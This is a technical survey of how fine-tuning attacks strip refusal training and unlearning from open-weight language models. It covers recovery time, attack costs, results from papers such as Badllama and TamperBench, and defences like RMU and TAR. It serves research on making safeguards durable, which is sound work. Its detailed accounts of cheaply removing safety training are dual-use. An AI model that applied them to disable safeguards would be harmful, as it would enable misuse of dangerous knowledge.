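Let *θ*₀ be the weights the attacker starts with and *θₜ* the weights after *t* steps of fine-tuning. Let *L*(*θ*) be the model's average loss on a set of harmful examples. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues define the recovery time for an attack *A* as

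*τ*(*A*) = the least *t* for which E[*L*(*θₜ*)] ≤ *ε*.

The model counts as harmful again when its loss falls to the threshold *ε*. The attack *A* specifies which weights to train, what update rule to use, how large the steps are and how to draw the batches. The symbol E means an average over the attack's random choices, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls to *ε*, the recovery time is infinite.

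A model with a single weight, *a*, shows how this works. Suppose its loss on the harmful task is ½(*a* − 1)² and training has left it at *a* = 0, where the loss is 0.5. The slope of the loss is *a* − 1, so a step with learning rate *η* multiplies the distance from 1 by (1 − *η*). After *t* steps the loss is

½(1 − *η*)^(2*t*).

If *ε* is 0.005, a hundredth of the starting loss, an attacker needs 22 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, four with a rate of 0.5, and one with a rate of 1.

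### Why a guarantee must cover the cheapest attack

A developer who tested this model only at a learning rate of 0.1 would report a recovery time of 22 steps. That would be true of the attack in the test, but no real attacker has to use the same learning rate. A guarantee therefore has to take the minimum over the whole set 𝒜 of attacks that it allows:

*τ* = min *τ*(*A*) over all *A* in 𝒜.

*Representation Noising* (2024) states the defender's goal in the same terms, as maximising the minimum number of steps a successful attack needs. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* calls a defence weak if it only raises this number above the attacker's budget, and strong if no amount of training can push the model past the harmfulness threshold.

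The choice of attack makes a large difference to how long a safeguard lasts. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a model that its makers had trained to resist fine-tuning. At a low learning rate, the model still scored close to chance on a biology test after 510 steps. At a learning rate ten times higher, it passed 60% after about 66 steps.

Each experiment of this kind puts an upper limit on the minimum number of steps needed to break the safeguard. If an attack succeeds in 66 steps, the safeguard lasts at most 66 steps, but someone may find an attack that takes ten. Showing that a safeguard lasts at least a certain number of steps requires a proof that covers every attack in 𝒜, including ones nobody has tried.

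Password hashes can have shortcuts too, as Biham showed with crypt. But the basic attack on a good hash is still guessing, and Percival proved a limit on how much shortcuts could save an attacker against an idealised scrypt. By contrast, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues write that earlier methods for resisting fine-tuning had no theoretical guarantees.

A guarantee also depends on which attacks 𝒜 includes. Rescaling the weights takes no training steps but can reduce the number needed afterwards, so the guarantee has to cover attackers who rescale first. Some attacks involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts, or the numbers it computes between input and output, with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes. A safeguard with a recovery time of a million steps could still fail immediately against such an attack.

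### Converting steps into money

A step on a large model costs more than a step on a small one, so recovery times need converting before anyone can compare them with an attacker's budget. A standard estimate for the number of arithmetic operations in training is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the individual weights. For each token, a weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the software works out the slopes.

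Take a model with 7 billion parameters and an attack of 100 steps, each on a batch of 32,768 tokens. The attack processes about 3.3 million tokens, so it needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

A modern AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the attack in about six minutes. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, it would cost about 30 cents.

| Size of model | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
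|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 6 minutes on one chip, $0.30 | 10 hours, $29 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 14 hours, $41 | 57 days, $4,100 |

The larger model would not fit on one chip, but an attacker could split the same work among many. Even the most expensive attack in the table would be within the $10,000 budget that Nevo gave for a professional opportunist.

These figures are probably too low. They cover a single run by an attacker who already knows the right settings, and real runs have overheads the formula leaves out. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 steps on a model of about 7 billion parameters cost around $200, seven times the figure in the table. Ten thousand steps is also the longest that any published safeguard has lasted, according to the essay.

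The calculation for the larger model assumes that recovery takes the same number of steps at any size, and the essay's author knew of no published measurements that would test this. Larger models may need fewer steps, because they learn more from each example.

Attackers also need suitable examples and some expertise. Henderson and colleagues treat the data an attacker needs separately from the compute, since good examples are scarce for some harmful tasks. Expertise is becoming less of a barrier as AI agents become able to do more of the machine-learning engineering.

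For these reasons, no one has an estimate for fine-tuning comparable to Percival's for passwords. The table gives the price of particular attacks, and the cheapest successful attack might cost much less.

### The ceiling on any safeguard

Suppose a developer wanted an attack on the 7-billion-parameter model to cost $1 million, the highest figure Nevo gave for one operation by a crime syndicate. At the same prices, the safeguard would have to last about 350 million steps, or 11 trillion tokens. That is roughly as much text as developers use to train a model of this size from scratch. An attacker could then train a new model instead of using the stolen weights.

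Henderson and colleagues built this limit into their definition of success. They measure what a set of weights is worth to an attacker by the compute it saves:

saving = compute needed from random weights − compute needed from the given weights,

where both amounts are for reaching the same performance on the harmful task. A perfect safeguard reduces the saving to zero. Making the weights even harder to fine-tune achieves nothing more, because the attacker would start from random weights instead.

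An attacker may also be able to get the same ability from an open-weight model. The protection that a safeguard provides is therefore at most

min(cost of breaking it, cost of training afresh, cost of using another model).

The cost of training from scratch may overstate the ceiling. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that most of a model's original training data is irrelevant to any particular misuse, so an attacker might need only a fraction of it. The cost is also falling. The essay uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold each year, while hardware gets about 1.4 times cheaper. Together these cut the cost by a factor of 4.2 a year, or 74 over three years, so a model that cost $10 million to train would cost about $135,000 to reproduce three years later.

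If attacks on safeguards got cheaper at the same rate, a safeguard meant to cost at least $10,000 to break three years from now would have to cost about $740,000 to break today. If only hardware improved, the figure would be about $27,000. The higher figure is less certain because better methods for training models from scratch won't necessarily speed up fine-tuning as much.

Training a frontier model from scratch still costs far more than known attacks. One participant in the online discussion *What attack budget are you imagining defending against?* suggested planning for China or large terrorist groups to spend 1% to 10% of the cost of training from scratch. For GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, that would be about $0.8 million to $8 million. The same participant saw no promising way to defend against attackers with that much money. Another replied that a safeguard that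 costs almost as much to remove as training a new model could be very valuable if governments could detect large training runs, because attackers could not then train a replacement in secret.

Open-weight models often further limit how much effort safeguards can demand of an attacker. Henderson and colleagues observed that malicious users can switch to an equally capable open model if one exists, and Casper put such models only a few months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. The least protected of these models determines how much effort misuse takes, much as the MD5 tokens determined how hard Ashley Madison's passwords were to crack. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it decided to publish gpt-oss, after fine-tuning a version for malicious tasks and concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Transformer calls this standard a moving target.

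The ceiling therefore depends on which ability the thief wants. If an open-weight model already has that ability and its safeguards are easy to remove, even a perfect safeguard on the stolen model adds almost nothing. If only the stolen model has that ability, the safeguard could be useful until an open-weight model catches up, which would take a few months at the pace Casper described.

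## How fine-tuning undoes refusal training and unlearning

Refusal training and unlearning both start from a trained model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model not to share it, and unlearning tries to remove it. Published attacks reverse both with very little fine-tuning, often fewer than a hundred steps.

### Refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins

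*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared refusal-trained models with their base models, which have only been pretrained. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers supplied "I apologize, but I cannot" as the first words of its answer. The same opening lowered the rate for the base version of Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text opening with an apology seldom goes on to comply.

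Refusal training can therefore get most of its effect by making the model likely to open with a refusal. To find out whether it does this, the researchers measured how far the two models' predictions differ at each token, using a quantity called the KL divergence:

*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) ln[*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)]

Here *p*(*v*) is the probability that the refusal-trained model gives token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the models agree exactly, *D* is zero. Suppose the refusal-trained model begins with a refusal 96% of the time and the base model 5% of the time. Counting only two outcomes, refusal and non-refusal, *D* is 2.7. If later in the response one model gives a token a 50% chance and the other 45%, *D* is only 0.005.

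In both Llama and Gemma, the refusal-trained model differed from the base model on harmful answers much more at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, it continued the answer much as the base model would. Someone who runs the weights can also choose an answer's first words. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from almost zero to more than 50%.

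The researchers trace this to how refusal training works. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start to comply and then stop. When a program scores the model's own answers instead, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever begins a harmful answer, so the scoring has almost nothing to correct.

This also explains why fine-tuning works so fast. The loss on a harmful example is the sum of −ln *p* over its tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token. If the model gives a compliant first token a probability of 0.001, that token's loss is 6.9, while a later token with a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.5. The gradient is therefore largest where refusal training made its largest changes, so the first training steps mainly reverse those changes. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose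 from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tests two remedies. The first, training the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, often made it more robust to attacks that write the start of its answer, and to similar tricks. The second is a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the first few tokens of the model's answers can change. This can protect a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' behalf, but a thief would use a different loss.

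*ShallowDefend*, published in October 2026, still describes current models' safety training as shallow in this sense. Its method makes the model assess a request before deciding whether to answer, which spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment. That removes the weak point at the first few words, but a thief could presumably change the assessment by fine-tuning too.

### The first fine-tuning attacks

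Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that an attacker needs little to undo a model's refusal training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to GPT-3.5 Turbo's weights. Then they sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. The table shows how often GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer its highest harmfulness rating.

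| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8%, 91.8% | 0.3%, 80.0% |
| 10 harmless examples that teach total obedience | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar collection | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

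The starting rates differ because the researchers used different system prompts with each set of data. The attack with ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 and took five training steps on Llama. Ten examples could not have taught a model how to answer 330 different requests, none of which were among the examples, so the models must already have had the knowledge.

The Alpaca and Dolly results apply to honest users. A business that fine-tunes a model for its own work can weaken the model's refusals without intending to or noticing. The researchers suggest that the model may forget part of its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may work against refusing. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more.

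A company that runs the fine-tuning can reduce the harm by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data. Mixing 100 of these into the 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. This doesn't help once the weights are stolen, because the thief chooses the training data.

In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) described doing this to a model ten times larger. The attack cost less than $200, including generating the training examples, and used one graphics processor. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests before the attack and five afterwards. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, went from 62% to 63%, so the attack did not measurably reduce its general ability.

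LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheap by leaving the original weights alone. Where the model multiplies its input *x* by a large grid of weights *W*, LoRA adds a correction:

output = *Wx* + *BAx*

Training changes only *A* and *B*, which are long and thin. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. The attacker can also store *W* at lower precision to save memory.

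By July 2024 the computing cost had dropped much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and from the 8-billion-parameter version in five minutes for under $0.50. These figures are not quite comparable with the earlier $200 budget, which also covered making the training data. Such an attack produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model.

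### Searching for the worst case

These early experiments showed that certain settings worked on certain models. To find the most damage an attacker could do, researchers have to search across settings. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. A program tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, or 360 attempts per model.

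They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rates how fully and usefully a model answers harmful requests. They counted only attempts that kept the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, within 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search can select models that comply with everything but are much less capable. For example, one attack on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

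The most effective attack on every model produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the highest scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. In 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was a form of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful fine-tuning with a prompting trick. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, compared with 0.82 for plain harmful fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, so an attacker would lose little by using the standard methods.

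Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose makers had tried to strengthen their safeguards:

- ReFAT simulates the removal of the model's refusal mechanism during training.
- LAT disturbs the model's internal calculations during training.
- RR, also called circuit breakers, disrupts the calculations that lead to harmful answers.
- CRL extends RR by training the model to separate harmful and harmless requests internally.
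- TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

CRL reduced the average damage from innocent fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but its worst score was 0.87, nearly the same as the undefended model's 0.88. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of those errors occurred because the model didn't give its answer as a letter, but it still scored only 24% with a more lenient grader that accepted other formats.

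TAR's measured benefit also depends on which grader scores the answers. With a second StrongREJECT grader, its average score under malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. This improvement is much larger than with the main grader, but it doesn't make up for the loss of general ability.

The researchers then applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful examples in the data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster, it cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That could be useful to a company that offers fine-tuning and can restrict what customers do. Against full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, every version they tuned still scored at least 0.82.

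Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, affected model families differently. After an attack, the post-trained Qwen3 models generally scored lower than their base models, and they refused more often and gave poorer harmful answers. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model. The post-trained Llama 3 models usually scored higher than their base models, most clearly at 1 billion parameters and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. They refused about as often but gave better answers, so more post-training may make a stolen model more useful to the thief.

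Most of these models are small, but preliminary tests suggest that larger models are no more resistant. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

### How unlearning methods work

If refusal training fails because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a natural next step is to remove that knowledge. Unlearning does this by fine-tuning the finished model, which is much cheaper than training a new one on safer data. Most methods use a forget set of text about the dangerous subject and a retain set of ordinary text, which helps preserve the model's other knowledge.

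RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning, is one of the most widely tested methods. For every token, a model computes a series of internal states, which are long lists of numbers, on the way from its input to its prediction. RMU trains a few of the model's layers so that dangerous text produces a meaningless state, leaving the later layers with nothing useful to work on. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its loss, which in simplified notation is

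loss = mean over forget set of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² + *α* × mean over retain set of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖².

Here *h*(*t*) is the state that the model in training computes for token *t*, and *h*₀(*t*) is the state the original model computed. The vector **u** is a random direction of length 1, fixed throughout training, and *c* sets how far along it the target lies. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two states. The first term pulls the states for dangerous text towards the target *c***u**, and the second keeps the states for ordinary text close to the original model's. *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

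Suppose a state has only two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 10, so the target is (6, 8). If the original model computes the state (1, 2) for a token in the text to be forgotten, the forget term starts at 5² + 6² = 61, and training lowers it by moving the state towards (6, 8). If the token is in ordinary text, the retain term starts at zero and grows if the state moves. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains a variant, Adaptive RMU, which adjusts the size of the target according to the size of the original state.

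*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced both the WMDP tests and this approach to unlearning. In an early version of the paper, the method was called CUT and moved the states in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge instead of a random one. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons, CUT reduced the score of the model Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though it lost much of its knowledge of ordinary virology.

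Two further tests were encouraging. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states did barely better than guessing at the answers. An automated search for prompts that would extract the knowledge still failed after 2,500 steps, though it had taken fewer than 50 to succeed against the original model. But neither test changed the weights, and the paper acknowledged that CUT did not prevent relearning in models whose weights are public.

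Another family of methods uses gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training rule:

new weight = old weight + *η* × (slope of the loss on the forget set)

Each step makes the model worse at predicting the dangerous text. The trouble is that −ln *p* has no upper limit. Reducing the probability of a word from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles its loss from 4.6 to 9.2, and training can go on raising the loss until the model is useless for everything. Gradient difference counters this with a second term for the retain set:

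loss = −(loss on forget set) + *α* × (loss on retain set)

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model not to produce the dangerous text, using weaker updates as the model becomes less likely than the original to produce it. NPO-SAM also aims for weights where small changes do not bring the knowledge back. ELM instead trains the model to write about the dangerous subject as someone without expertise would.

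### Hidden or erased

A low score after unlearning could mean that the model has lost the knowledge, or that it no longer uses it to answer questions. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) tested RMU and another method, LLMU, and found signs of the second. In some cases, rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it raised accuracy more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on unrelated data almost completely restored performance, though such data could not have taught the model the missing facts.

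Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, set out to separate hidden from erased knowledge more carefully. They define erasure by asking what would happen if a fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the model had learned that instead, would the weights after unlearning be predictably different? If so, they still carry information about the date. In symbols, with *Y* for the answer, *θ* for the trained weights and *U*(*θ*) for the weights after unlearning, complete erasure means

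*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

No one can directly calculate how much information is left in a large model's weights after unlearning, so researchers devised an attack to estimate it. They took a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the other fifth. The fine-tuning could not teach the model the test facts, so any it recalled must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

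They compared the result with the original model after the same fine-tuning:

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of original model after retraining

The study tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The facts included historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

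This measure slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that knew nothing would still get some answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 65% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57% after the attack. Counting only the points above the 25% expected from guessing, the attack would still have recovered about four-fifths of the model's knowledge.

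Several checks support the conclusion that the knowledge was hidden. To make sure that the facts used for retraining didn't give away the test facts, the researchers invented random birthdays for made-up people. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on the test set after training on the rest. The researchers also strengthened the unlearning to test whether the need to protect other knowledge had limited it. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut the model's accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy on the historical dates.

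In another test, researchers taught a model a set of birthdays, then deliberately hid that knowledge. They trained the early layers until the model got 98% right, then froze those layers and ran unlearning on the later ones. The frozen layers had not changed, so they still held the knowledge. Unlearning cut the score to 35%, but retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%.

The attack can show that knowledge survived unlearning, but a failed attack would not prove that the knowledge was erased. If an unlearning method hid each fact differently, recovering some facts might not help recover the rest. Results also depend on how the model learned the facts. When the researchers taught a model random birthdays by fine-tuning and then used gradient difference or training on wrong answers to remove them, the recovery rate was below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more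 superficially than pretraining does. Experiments that insert facts by fine-tuning and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

### How fast the knowledge returns

A thief may not care whether fine-tuning uncovers old knowledge or teaches it afresh, as long as it is quick. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues measured how quickly fine-tuning raised WMDP-Bio scores in models that other teams had put through unlearning. They trained each model on 1,020 of the test's questions and stopped when it answered more than 60% of the remaining 255 correctly. The table gives averages over three runs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

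| Method | Score before the attack | Steps to pass 60% | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 20 | 63% |
| ELM | 20% | 23 | 62% |
| RMU | 26% | 30 | 63% |
| NPO | 28% | 40 | 62% |
| NPO-SAM | 28% | 43 | 63% |
| Gradient difference | 23% | 70 | 62% |

The model with no unlearning needed 20 steps to get past 60%, so ELM delayed the attacker by about three steps and RMU by about ten. Each step used six questions, so the attack on ELM used about 140 questions. If each question and its options take 150 tokens, then by the formula for training compute, this attack would take about two and a half seconds on one modern AI chip.

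The results depended heavily on the learning rate. RMU reached 60% in about 23 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵, but at 10⁻⁶ it had not reached 60% after 510 steps and finished at 56%. Gradient difference lasted longest in the table, but its runs varied widely, and at the higher rate it reached 60% in only about 50 steps.

These experiments do not show how much of the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. The training and test questions come from the same benchmark and may share facts, which is why Deeb and Roger removed overlapping questions from theirs. The attacked models also scored above the original model's 48%, so fine-tuning must have taught them something new about either biology or the test. A real attacker might not find training material as well organized as a set of exam questions. The comparison with the model that had no unlearning is still fair because both received the same training,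 and it shows that most of these methods delayed the attack very little.

### Attempts to make unlearning last

The quick recovery may be due to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's internal states. These states vary a lot along a few main directions and much less along the others. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that standard RMU acts largely along the main directions, where changes are easy to reverse. It proposes a variant that removes those directions from the state and applies the forget term only to what is left. Unlearning then acts on the minor directions, where the paper predicts changes will be harder for an attacker to reverse.

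Another idea is to move the weights further from where they started, so that an attacker has further to go. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) proposed weight-space regularisation, which encourages this during unlearning, in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They tested it on image classifiers, and it is uncertain how well it would work for large language models. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues point out that pretrained weights are already close to good weights for many tasks, and that earlier gradient-ascent methods designed to increase the distance were ineffective.

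*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies ordinary unlearning to a model, then distils it into a new model that starts from random weights. The new model is trained to match the old model's outputs, so it can't learn any hidden knowledge that doesn't affect them.

The experiments tried to remove Korean and the ability to multiply and divide. They compared models that had only undergone unlearning with distilled students, and with models retrained from scratch as the ideal. Under fine-tuning, the models with unlearning alone relearned quickly. The students behaved like their teachers before the attack but relearned substantially more slowly. This fits Deeb and Roger's finding, because a student that copies only its teacher's behaviour should not acquire the knowledge hidden in the teacher. But these are broad skills, and the benefit might be smaller for dangerous facts that an attacker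 can reteach from a few documents.

Distillation gives up most of the compute savings that made unlearning attractive. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running a teacher of the same size adds about two more. A student trained on as much text as the original model would therefore need about a third more compute than the original pretraining run. Using less text would reduce the compute but could leave the student less capable. The developer would also have to delete or closely guard the original model and the teacher, because a thief who got either would not need to attack the student.

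## Training a model so that later fine-tuning fails

Some methods prepare a model for attackers who will fine-tune it, whereas refusal training and most unlearning methods prepare it for people who send it requests. The developer trains the model so that an attacker's fine-tuning makes little progress or ruins the model. Henderson and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2022, and most of the methods date from 2025 or later. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen of these methods and tested six.

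### Two strategies

A thief wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still capable, so a defence can succeed by preventing either. Twelve of the fifteen methods are what Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring defences, which try to stop fine-tuning from making the model harmful. The other three are self-destruction defences, which try to make the model lose its general ability as it becomes harmful.

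Anchoring and self-destruction differ in how they are meant to affect two losses. The harmful loss, *L*ₕ, is the model's average prediction loss on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The ordinary loss, *L*ₒ, is its average loss on ordinary tasks. A fine-tuning attack pushes *L*ₕ down. Anchoring is meant to keep *L*ₕ high during the attack, while self-destruction is meant to make *L*ₒ rise as *L*ₕ falls. Despite its title, Henderson and colleagues' *Self-Destructing Models* presents an anchoring method, MLAC, which is meant to keep *L*ₕ high.

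### Four loss templates

All fifteen defences build on an ordinary alignment loss,

*L*ₐ(*θ*) = *L*ᵣ(*θ*) + *L*ₒ(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the model's weights and *L*ᵣ is the loss on refusals of harmful requests. Without *L*ₒ, training could produce a model that refused harmful requests and was useless for everything else. The defences differ in what they add, and Zloczower and colleagues found only four patterns.

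Six of the fifteen try to put the model in a region where small changes do not affect its behaviour:

loss = max{*L*ₐ(*θ* + *δ*) : *δ* in Δ} + *λ* *L*ₒ(*θ*)

Here *δ* is a change to the model and Δ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, usually all those below a certain size. Training searches for the change in Δ that does the most damage, then adjusts *θ* to reduce that damage. The number *λ* sets how much the ordinary loss counts. One example, VAA, first fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data to find which refusals the copy loses. In the real training, it perturbs the weights and concentrates on whichever group of examples, lost or kept, the model currently handles worse. In Vaccine, a related method, *δ* is a change to the model's internal states.

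A second pattern tries to remove the information an attacker would build on:

loss = *L*ₐ(*θ*) − *β* *L*ₕ(*θ*) + *α* *P*(*θ*; *D*ₕ)

The minus sign means that training raises the harmful loss. *P* measures how much usable structure remains in the model's internal states when it processes the harmful examples *D*ₕ, and *α* and *β* set the balance between the terms. RepNoise, described below, works this way.

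Look-ahead defences run a practice attack during training:

loss = *L*ₐ(*θ*) + *λ* *R*(*θ*′), with *θ*′ = SimAttack(*θ*; *D*ₕ)

The practice attack fine-tunes the model on harmful examples and produces the weights *θ*′. The penalty *R* is high if the attacked model does not behave as the developer intends. TAR, the best-known method of this kind, aims for the attacked model to have learned nothing from the attack. CTRAP uses the same formula to make the model self-destruct, with a penalty that trains the attacked model to give a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.

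The last pattern leaves out the practice attack and ties harmful learning to damage directly:

loss = *L*ₐ(*θ*) + *C*(*θ*; *D*ₕ, *D*ₒ)

*D*ₒ is a set of ordinary examples, and the coupling term *C* is low when improving on *D*ₕ would make the model worse on *D*ₒ. SEAM creates this coupling using the gradients of the two losses. SDD instead uses training data that pairs harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant answers, in the hope that unlearning those answers will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

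### TAR: practising against a simulated attack

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) applied Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) mainly to dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

They begin with ordinary unlearning, which gives every token a random vector and trains the model's internal states on dangerous text to line up with those vectors. By itself this cut the model's WMDP-Bio score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 61.6% on average. The tamper-resistance training comes next and repeats the following round 750 times:

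1. Copy the current weights *θ* and fine-tune the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along the attack, measure a tamper-resistance loss on a separate batch of dangerous text, and work out its slope, *g*₁.
3. Measure a retain loss on ordinary text with the unattacked weights, and work out its slope, *g*₂.
4. Throw the attacked copy away and use both slopes to update *θ*.

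The choice of tamper-resistance loss made a large difference. The obvious choice is to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, as MLAC does. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the simulated attacker's loss shot up for the first few steps and then fell quickly, so the attack still worked. They used the entropy of the model's predictions instead:

entropy = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) is the probability of token *v* and the sum runs over all tokens. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely. With four possible tokens at 25% each, it is 1.39; if the model gives one token 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. TAR trains for high entropy after the attack, so the attacked model should still be guessing when it reads dangerous text. Eventually the simulated attacker made no headway at any of its 64 steps.

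Calculating *g*₁ exactly would take a lot of computation, because the attack adds a change to *θ* that itself depends on *θ* through all 64 steps. TAR treats this change as a fixed offset, so it takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The retain loss has two parts:

retain loss = prediction loss on ordinary text + ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖²

Here *h*(*x*) is the model's internal state for ordinary text *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) is the state before tamper-resistance training began. The second part, like the retain term in RMU, penalises the model for processing ordinary text differently. The combined update is

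new *θ* = *θ* − *η*(*λ*₁*g*₁ + *λ*₂*g*₂).

For biology, *λ*₁ was 4 and *λ*₂ was 1. If *g*₁ is 0.5 and *g*₂ is −1 for a given weight, the bracket is 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1, so the weight goes down, which helps against tampering but slightly harms ordinary ability. If both multipliers were 1, the bracket would be −0.5 and the weight would go up. In the finished models, raising *λ*₁ from 1 to 4 likewise lowered the average WMDP-Bio score after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered the score on unrelated MMLU subjects from 62.5% to 54.7%.

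Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the model in 24 to 26 ways per subject and averaged the results. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The table compares TAR with RMU. General ability is the MMLU score, excluding subjects related to the dangerous one.

| Dangerous subject | No defence | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | General ability, no defence and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
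| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

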